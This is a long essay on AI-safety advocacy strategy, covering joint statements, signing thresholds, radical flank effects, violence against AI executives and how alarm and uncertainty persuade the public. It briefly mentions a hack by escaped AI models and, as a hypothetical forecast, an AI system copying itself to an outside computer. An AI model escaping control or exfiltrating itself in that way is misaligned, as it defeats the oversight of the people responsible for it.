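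The two camps also leave out many people. In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI safety, 26% of 39 voters wanted to pause AI immediately, 21% wanted to pause if some event or threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. The sample is tiny, but people who would pause only under certain conditions don't fit neatly into either camp. Amodei is also hard to place. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that he had called for slowing the race towards superintelligence, though his company is still taking part in it.

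### Waiting for someone else to sign

An employee of one of the top AI companies told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he had not feared for his career. In response, Tegmark publicly invited people in that position to email him and say how many colleagues, such as five or ten, would have to sign for them to sign too.

*Pacing the Frontier* reduced the same fear by letting people sign anonymously. In a copy of the list from 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Anonymous signatures still add to the total, but they do less to reassure a nervous colleague, who can't tell from them whether anyone on their own team has signed.

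Nervousness about speaking up can hide what a group thinks. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others don't. Each keeps quiet, and everyone takes the silence as evidence that they are alone. A joint statement can end this by making the view common knowledge, but only if enough people sign before they know that others agree.

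In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of collective behavior in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Thresholds differ because people differ in how much they have to lose and how strongly they feel.

Suppose ten researchers at an AI company all privately support a statement, but each will sign only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are all different, one each from 0 to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs first, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1. Their two names are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have signed.

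Suppose the second researcher has just taken out a mortgage and wants to see two names before signing instead of one. The thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first researcher still signs, but no one else does, because the others all need to see at least two names and there is only one.

To work out where any such list will stop, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. The list keeps growing while F(n) is greater than n, and stops at the first n for which

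F(n) = n

In the original group this first happens at n = 10. After the change, F(1) = 1, so it happens at n = 1. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6 and nobody has changed their mind about AI, but an outsider would see unanimous support in the first group and a lone eccentric in the second.

Tegmark's offer can fix this. If all ten researchers privately send him their conditions, he can see that publishing all ten names together would satisfy everyone, since each person would have nine co-signatories and nobody asks for more. But this would fail if the second researcher refused outright. The most cautious of the remaining nine would have only eight co-signatories and withdraw. The next most cautious would then have seven and withdraw too, and so on until only the first researcher was left. One refusal rarely has such a large effect in real groups, but the example shows why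 organisers try so hard to get a few well-known names early.

We can learn little from a missing name. The people who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* under their own names include the heads of MIRI, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. Leaders of other AI safety groups may have stayed off the list because they thought the accusation against Anthropic was unfair, or they may have agreed with it but worried about their relations with the company. Organisers are often tempted to claim that many more people agree with them in private. Some of those who stay silent do disagree, and the claim is hard to check because private supporters would have to identify themselves to confirm it.

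### What vague wording costs

Vague wording can make people more willing to sign, because they have less to defend if a manager or journalist asks about the statement. But later readers may not understand it the way the signatories did.

Soares gives the example of *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of recent incidents, such as that month's hack by escaped AI models. He thinks many signatories mean that future systems could replicate, improve themselves and replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible, but says that this was deliberate and the right decision. He also observes that many opponents ignored the statement's careful distinctions and attacked it as if it had asked for an immediate slowdown. The softer wording may have reassured signatories more than it placated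 critics.

Tegmark defends loose definitions by arguing that political will has to come first. He points out that people agreed to ban child pornography before lawyers settled exactly who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but those people already knew clear examples of what they wanted to ban, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

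The extinction statement is even more open to interpretation. A policymaker told an organiser of the privately circulated ban statement that the extinction statement was ambiguous because it did not make clear that experts wanted countries to cooperate to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence that could cause extinction. The organiser added that readers could plausibly take it as a request for more funding for the experts' own work. Many signatories were researchers, and research is one way to reduce a risk, so a minister who read the statement that way could fund a few laboratories and reasonably believe she had done what they asked.

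## Whether extreme voices help or hurt moderate ones

Drafters can keep the claim that doom is nearly certain out of a joint statement, but they can't stop others in the movement from making it. A minister who receives a mild statement from a respected professor may have seen a protester on the news that morning saying AI will kill us all. Leicht expects opponents to use such protesters against everyone who works on AI safety, while the PauseAI volunteer who replied to Shlegeris expects the protesters to make the professor's job easier. Sociologists have debated this question since the 1980s, using evidence from other movements.

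### Donations to the civil rights movement

Many Americans believed that militant black activists had done the civil rights movement more harm than good. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", checked this by collecting figures on how much money seven organisations received from outsiders, such as churches, unions, foundations and companies, between 1952 and 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate of the seven, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) was the most radical. Morgan (1990) reviews the resulting book in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*.

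Outside income generally rose for the moderate groups from 1957 and generally fell after 1965 for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two groups at the radical end. Haines concluded that the radicals had led white donors to support the moderates instead of turning against the whole movement. He also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that both laws met old demands of the moderate groups.

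His evidence has large gaps. About 46% of the income in his data is either estimated or missing, and he has no figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, though he uses both as examples of radicals. Even better financial records wouldn't show whether radicals caused the donations to moderates. White sympathy for civil rights could have grown for other reasons and brought in the donations by itself. The moderates' success may even have caused some of the radicalism, if activists turned to harsher tactics because moderates were getting most of the attention.

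More money also had drawbacks. Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the biggest funder of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) helped shift the organisation's agenda substantially. If donors in the 1960s behaved similarly, they may have funded moderate groups partly to keep them moderate.

Psychologists distinguish two ways radicals could affect how people see moderates. One is contrast, where someone who wants safety tests looks reasonable next to someone who wants to burn down a laboratory. The other is association, where people who dislike the radicals transfer some of that dislike to anyone who seems to be on the same side. Both can happen at once, even in the same person, so researchers measure their net effect.

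Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* lists rhetoric, as well as objectives and tactics, among the things that can make a group look radical. But a frightening book may not affect moderates in the same way as a riot.

### Testing demands and tactics separately

Radicals often combine extreme demands with extreme tactics, so it is hard to tell from history which of the two affects moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated demands from tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 participants.

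In the first experiment, Simpson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,116 people to read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group, which varied its agenda and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating, or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals, and said how much they supported this second group.

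The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its activists either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group, again the same for all participants, lobbied governments, organised petitions, demonstrated peacefully and trained local people.

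These were the average levels of support for the moderate second group:

| What people had read about the first group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Across both agendas, radical tactics raised support for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2, and for the moderate animal rights group from 5.01 to 5.25. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Climate participants were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events.

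In the climate experiment, one group's radical agenda had no significant effect on any outcome for the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, it made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group but did not significantly change their support for it. In both experiments, a radical agenda clearly reduced support for the group that held it. Support for that group in the animal rights experiment was 4.46 out of 7 with a moderate agenda and 2.53 with a radical one. Radical tactics lowered its support by about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99.

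Simpson and colleagues think contrast explains the benefit of radical tactics. After reading about stone-throwers, people rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical, identified with the group more, and supported it more. But the experimenters didn't control how radical the group seemed or how much people identified with it, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. The researchers suspect tactics mattered more than agendas because the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

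This matters for AI because the claim of near-certain doom is much closer to an agenda than to a tactic. MIRI's tactics are lawful and conventional: it publishes books and papers, talks to politicians and asks for a treaty. If the results carry over, its claims would somewhat reduce support for MIRI and do little for people like Shlegeris. Defenders of strong claims couldn't cite the experiments as evidence that extreme statements make moderates look reasonable, because that part of the theory got the least support.

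The experiments don't show that the benefit is zero, however. One reason is that the radical agendas were not as shocking as the radical tactics. On a 100-point scale, people rated the climate group's tactics as 46 points more radical in the radical version, but its agenda only 26 points more radical. Suppose that a point of radicalness helps moderates equally, whether it comes from the agenda or from the tactics. A radical agenda should then have raised support for the moderates by

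3.8 × 26/46 ≈ 2.2 points

If the four groups of participants were the same size, the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for the agenda's effect of roughly −2 to +3 points, a range that includes 2.2. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from a radical agenda unlikely, but a modest benefit, a modest harm and no effect are all still possible.

The other reason is that neither experiment varied how certain anyone was about a forecast. The radical climate group demanded an end to fossil fuels within a year, but it did not tell people that they would almost certainly die. Listeners might partly believe a forecast, so it can affect them in a way that a demand can't. Someone who hears that the risk is 95% and rejects the number might find 20% sensible by comparison, or might stop trusting everyone who estimates the probability of extinction. Another listener might raise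 their own estimate from 2% to 10% and support the moderates because they are more frightened.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They would describe an AI group to participants, keeping its demand and tactics the same and varying only whether it puts the risk at 5%, 50% or 99%, and then ask about a second, moderate group. It would help to ask some participants about the second group a week or two later. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession encourages people to contrast them, whereas people who meet the second group later may remember only that activists of that sort are alarming.

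### Evidence from other protests

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) varied protesters' tactics but not their demands. For their first study, they invented a newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering and showed it to 485 people in Britain. The main group was always peaceful, while the smaller one was either peaceful or so aggressive that its members harassed anyone who showed no interest in their petition. Support for the main group was 3.36 out of 7 when the smaller group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was aggressive.

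That is half a standard deviation, much larger than the effect in the American experiments. Participants supported the peaceful group more when it appeared beside the aggressive one, even though, as association predicts, they also rated it as slightly more extreme.

In the second study, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. This time the peaceful group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, except among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. Support for the violent group was clearly lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70). If contrast works this way in AI, it would mostly shift support among people who are already worried and do little to broaden a coalition.

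Surveys around a real protest had similar results. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. The research group Social Change Lab commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

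Every participant lived through the same week, so there was no comparison group. The COP27 climate summit, held at the same time, could explain the overall rise. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should have raised support for climate policy, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support. That is a fair point, but people who followed the news unusually closely that fortnight might have learned more about both organisations for reasons unrelated to the contrast between them. There were also weak signs of polarisation. As awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, support for climate policies tended to rise among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall among those who didn't.

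The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents the rise in support for Friends of the Earth, equal to two million more supporters, as empirical evidence of a radical flank effect. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has a reason to interpret the survey favorably. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, write that surveys around real events support the effect only "to a very small extent", and that the question remains unsettled. Two of the three have belonged to other civil disobedience groups, which makes their caution more convincing.

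Two studies found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French people, more than twice the combined total in the four experiments above. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The experiment found no sign that a more moderate group benefited.

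Joly, Wagner and Carstens (*Worth the Risk?*, 2025) showed 1,698 people in Germany a news report of a climate protest held either in a park or on the street beside it. Readers rated the protesters' actions 8.0 out of 11 in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the road. The blockade did not change support for the protesters' demands or feelings about Fridays for Future, a more moderate group. The sample was mostly male and leaned left. Many participants had probably already made up their minds, because German newspapers had covered road blockades heavily. Of those who read about the park protest, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street.

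That mistake suggests one way association could work outside an experiment. People don't attribute every news story to the right organisation. Once they have a strong picture of what climate protesters do, they may apply it to protesters who haven't done those things.

### When moderates distance themselves

*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, may offer the most useful result for a coalition. It found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

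This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since most of them didn't tell readers what the two groups thought of each other. It can't explain all of it, because the moderates in the American and British experiments gained without distancing themselves from anyone.

A 2025 research review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals usually either help or harm moderates. This finding may partly be because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. Radicals can help without being liked, but only if people find their concerns understandable and don't feel that the radicals have crossed a moral line.

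The American experiments don't fit this last finding well, since the moderates gained even when the radicals threw stones at cars. But participants only read a sentence about the stones, which is different from seeing a burnt house and its owner on television, so the review is probably the better guide to the effects of serious violence.

Extreme voices may affect support for a moderate group and support for its cause differently, and studies conflict on the effect on the cause. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report six experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it, and in five of them it also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Feinberg and Willer found no such loss for the cause in the two experiments described above, which they later ran with Simpson. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate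 protests* (2025) describes an experiment with 511 people in Britain in which extreme protest hurt the activists themselves but increased concern about climate change. An AI safety group therefore shouldn't assume that the policy it wants becomes more popular whenever the group does.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the attacks

The AI movement is also split over tactics. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that two activists founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. PauseAI kept holding small, lawful protests. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and one of them later went on hunger strike outside an AI company.

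Both groups oppose the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), so they differ more in tactics than in agenda. According to the American experiments, moderates can benefit from that kind of difference. But the contrast works only on people who know about both groups. After the motorway protest, 92% of people in the British survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and few AI protest groups can be nearly as well known. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. Someone who has never heard of PauseAI is more likely to see both groups as the same people who are afraid of AI.

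In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies.

PauseAI US answered that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the person Stop AI had named. PauseAI's statement can still be true, since it was about the organisation and not one individual, and the protest may have come before the split. But a hostile journalist could make the denial look evasive with just a photograph from that protest.

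A more serious attack followed in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reported that he had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and that violence was against everything it stood for.

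Anyone can post on a public chat server, so 34 messages over two years are very weak evidence about PauseAI, though they are enough for a headline. The attack also differs from the experiments because the suspect does not seem to have acted for any group. Moderates can more easily contrast themselves with a rival organisation that has a name, a spokesman and a policy on nonviolence than with a lone attacker whom the public knows mainly for sharing their fears.

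Some people online sympathized with the suspect. Under posts about the attack, Transformer found Instagram users asking where they could contribute to his bail and a Reddit user praising his skill with a Molotov cocktail. These comments come from people who chose to post, so they aren't evidence of what the average voter thinks. They do show that condemning violence can put AI safety groups at odds with a few of the angry people McCoy and Sherman want to recruit.

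One suspect's case cannot settle whether the claim of near-certain doom encouraged the attack, and a court has yet to establish the suspect's motives. Transformer suggests that a radicalised young man who believes that everyone will die might see arson as the lesser evil. It also observes that climate activists have spoken about existential stakes for decades without the violence one would expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect, because climate campaigners rarely say that a few identifiable companies will probably kill everyone within years.

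The claim that superintelligence will almost certainly kill us all could harm moderates even if it never causes any violence. Someone who hears it may wonder why the speaker is only writing books, and conclude that more extreme action will follow. After an attack, that person would see the violence as the obvious consequence of the belief.

A lower risk estimate gives little protection against violence, because a one in five chance of eight billion deaths would also seem to justify almost anything to a person who reasons this way. Campaigners on both sides of the dispute about certainty therefore need to explain why the danger does not justify violence. Besides the moral argument, they can point out that attacking one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors abroad, and would make it harder to win the international agreement that MIRI thinks is the only way to survive.

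### Shared funders and staff

Every prominent AI safety group can condemn a firebombing, so the condemnation alone doesn't tell an outsider much. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that a group secretly approves of violence. A group that doesn't approve will condemn the attack 99% of the time, but one that does will also condemn it 95% of the time, to protect itself. After reading the condemnation, the journalist should put the chance of secret approval at

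(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 29%

or almost exactly where it was. Now suppose the journalist learns that the group turned away members who wanted to break the law, long before any attack. If 60% of peaceful groups would do that but only 10% of secretly violent ones, the chance falls from 30% to about 7%.

By this standard PauseAI has a fairly good case. If its account of the split is right, it refused to allow even nonviolent lawbreaking and lost members as a result. The Center for AI Safety also gave something up when it parted with Sherman over his remarks about burning down labs, although it acted only after the clips had surfaced. Stop AI's public attacks on others in the field also make it hard to believe that it takes orders from the AI safety establishment. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs a trust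 that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. Its supporters have criticised Yudkowsky as well.

The links between the other groups are closer. The leaders of PauseAI in the United States and Britain both came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, though the American leader, Holly Elmore, has become increasingly critical of them. She and Nate Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race rally in March 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Altman's home. Many prominent people in the field speak at the same conferences and have the same donors. Transformer itself had to disclose that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher and that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also the main funder of AI safety.

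Leicht's conclusion from such ties, that moderates will seldom look distinct from radicals, is too strong as a general rule. In June 1963, civil rights leaders and wealthy white donors set up a joint council that divided donations among groups ranging from SNCC to the NAACP. Haines's figures, which cover those years, show that the moderates still prospered. But those donors knew the groups well enough to tell them apart, whereas the people Leicht worries about know almost nothing about AI safety.

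Most voters will never look up who funds whom, so they hear about it largely from opponents and journalists. For example, in 2023 the British energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because both wanted to end new oil and gas licences. The comparison was useful to him because only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably. Berglund and colleagues think such talk may have strengthened support for new licences for a time, mainly among Conservative voters. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly its starting point, and Labour, by then in government, had kept its policy.

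A joint statement makes it harder for moderates to distance themselves from extreme voices, because it is a public list of people who have chosen to appear together. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the founder of PauseAI and several of the movement's most pessimistic forecasters. A professor who signed it can't truthfully deny any connection to them, even if she has never discussed protest tactics with them.

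She can still reject specific things. Opposing violence would not hurt her standing in the coalition, since her co-signatories oppose it too. Rejecting the claim that doom is nearly certain is more awkward, because some of them believe it. She could say that she puts the risk at 20%, thinks Soares is overconfident, and agrees with him that Anthropic should not be trusted. The Austrian experiment gives some reason to expect this to help her, although the moderates there disowned the radicals' actions, not their beliefs. It might also reduce support for Soares, as the peaceful groups reduced support for the violent ones in the fracking study. He would have little reason to object, since he has told people to state their real views plainly.

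## Whether alarm and certainty persuade the public

People who argue about whether "doom" puts the public off often conflate how bad the predicted outcome is with how sure the speaker is. A professor who puts the risk at 20% and a colleague who puts it at 99% are warning about the same disaster with different degrees of confidence. The 2023 extinction statement names about the worst possible outcome but gives no probability, so it is severe without being certain. The claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone is both severe and confident.

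A speaker can also be certain about either the outcome, as when someone puts the chance of extinction at 99%, or the probability itself, as when someone says the chance is exactly 20% and rejects 10% or 30%. Campaigners argue mostly about the first kind of certainty, while psychologists have run their better experiments on the second.

### Fear and the belief that one can act

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into doing something. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals work, and health organisations are split too. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they are ineffective.

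According to the Extended Parallel Process Model, a well-known theory, people's response to an alarming message depends on whether they think they can do anything about the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people need to believe both that the recommended action would work and that they can take it. Frightened people who believe this tend to deal with the danger, while those who feel helpless tend to manage their fear instead by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

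Fear also seems to change what people think more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared a frightening flipchart about tetanus with a version that wasn't frightening, and the same number of people got vaccinated after each.

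A voter who hears about superintelligence can do less about the danger than someone deciding about a vaccine, because no voter can stop superintelligence alone. Yudkowsky and Soares could leave readers feeling helpless by telling them that all existing plans will fail, but they also propose a treaty. If the theory is right, their message should persuade people who think governments could agree on a treaty and enforce it, but may backfire with people who think that is hopeless. The donor who took takeover risk seriously but told MacAskill that nobody would ever stop AI behaved much as the theory predicts.

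A master's student at Oxford tested different emotional appeals about AI on 1,200 Americans. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports that fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. For regulation, convincing people that the rules would be effective seemed even more important. The study varied the emotion in the message but not the probability of disaster.

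### Dire warnings about the climate

People who think alarm backfires often cite Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Feinberg and Willer proposed that dire news about global warming threatens people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect that belief by denying the news.

Their first experiment had 97 participants, all Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students answered questions about how just they thought the world was and then read a news article on global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. Scientific American's *Why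 dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before they took a survey on climate scepticism. Across the two experiments, dire messages without solutions increased scepticism among people with a strong belief in a just world, but not among others.

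Because the two endings differed in how solvable the problem looked, the first experiment tells us as much about hope as about severity. It did not vary how sure the writer was. Both experiments were also very small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

16 / d² people in each group

The first experiment had about 48 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The second could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.8. In the American experiments on radical flanks, radical tactics raised support for moderates by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take nearly 800 people in each group. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and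 colleagues (2021), who include Feinberg, call the original studies underpowered and propose replications with 6,860 participants. The two original experiments alone are a weak basis for advising anyone to tone down a warning.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with more complicated results. Researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise was meant to induce negative emotions about climate change. The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share climate information on social media. Afterward, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for a real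 tree for each page.

The gloomy exercise raised sharing by 12.1%, the largest gain of any exercise on any outcome. The best exercise for policy support, writing a letter to a member of a future generation, raised that support by only 2.6%. But people who did the gloomy exercise appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group, and the exercise seemed to reduce policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. Average belief was about 86 out of 100, so the overall averages mostly describe people who already believed in climate change.

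In an essay on Resilience, some of the researchers suggest that doom-laden messages lead people to post alarming things online and then take no further action. The tree results support this only partly, since the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience. The drop in policy support among doubters matters more for a coalition, because doubters are the people it needs to win over. Signing an online petition is also closer to sharing a post than to doing eight pages of dull work, so a frightening message could attract many signatures from people who will do nothing further.

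A later American study with 31,324 participants, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), tested 17 ways of getting people to take part in climate advocacy. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) credits the more positive messages with increasing participation. Like the 63-country study, the megastudy was about what moves people to act, and it doesn't show how sure a speaker should sound.

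### Admitting uncertainty

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, some people read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

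In one experiment, a vague sentence about uncertainty cut trust in a figure by three quarters of a standard deviation, while a numerical range had no clear effect. Across all four experiments combined, ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and vague sentences by 0.55. Ranges left trust in the people behind the numbers practically unchanged, while vague sentences lowered it by 0.21. The fourth experiment used a contested figure, net migration from the European Union, and people responded to the uncertainty in much the same way whatever they thought of immigration. On the BBC website, readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% just as much when the article added that it could be between 3.7% and 4.1%.

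In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found nearly the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 participants. Older research is a little less reassuring. In studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

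If these results carry over to AI, the professor would lose little by saying "between 10% and 30%", and would do better than by saying vaguely that nobody really knows. But the experiments were about present facts, and Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people treat uncertainty about the future differently and generally dislike it when they have to make decisions. The experiments also varied only how precisely someone knew a number, so we can't tell from them whether an audience would be more likely to believe a speaker who says 20% or one who says 99%.

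### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confident speakers tend to persuade people, but they lose more credibility than cautious ones when they are shown to be wrong. In 2007 the psychologists Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun, Barbara Spellman and Reid Hastie published two experiments on witness testimony. Witnesses who made an error lost more credibility if they had been confident about the mistaken point than if they had admitted doubt, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. In 2013 Sunita Sah, Don Moore and MacCoun found a similar penalty for confident advisers who were wrong. But when people couldn't find out how accurate an adviser was, or had to pay to find out, confident advisers persuaded them whether or not they were right.

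A forecast of extinction is very hard to check. Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 99% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and another gives 20%. Neither forecast can be scored until somebody builds superintelligence. If humanity then survives, the first person scores 0.98 and the second scores 0.04. If everyone dies, the first person has the much better score, but nobody is alive to record it.

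So people look at the pessimist's other predictions instead. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a pessimist's theory of AI is correct. The pessimist says that, on this theory, some event will probably happen by next year, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside computer. The reader thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening even if the theory is false. The reader's confidence in the theory should then change like this:

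| Probability the pessimist gave | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Rises from 50% to 67% | Falls to 25% |
| 99% | Rises from 50% to 71% | Falls to under 2% |

A pessimist who says 99% instead of 80% gains four points if the prediction comes true and loses over twenty if it fails. In practice, readers may decide that the theory is fine and the pessimist applied it carelessly. Yudkowsky's failed forecast about nanotechnology is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it is a fair reason to discount his confidence. A campaigner who is nearly certain of the final outcome would be wise to sound much less certain about dates and intermediate steps.

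### Tests of warnings about AI

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today, a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave little support to the idea that such talk distracts from present harms. They showed each participant either no headlines or five about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

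The extinction headlines had a modest effect, raising people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger, and with it the severity, but not the probability.

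*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to testing whether claims of near-certain doom persuade people. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the existential risk if AI development went largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

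The survey also asked whether people agreed with the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. So a talk based on the strongest claim did not reduce this audience's overall support for the minimal one. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 40 others answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left unconvinced. Soares was also testing his own talk without a control group, and nobody heard a version with a lower risk estimate.

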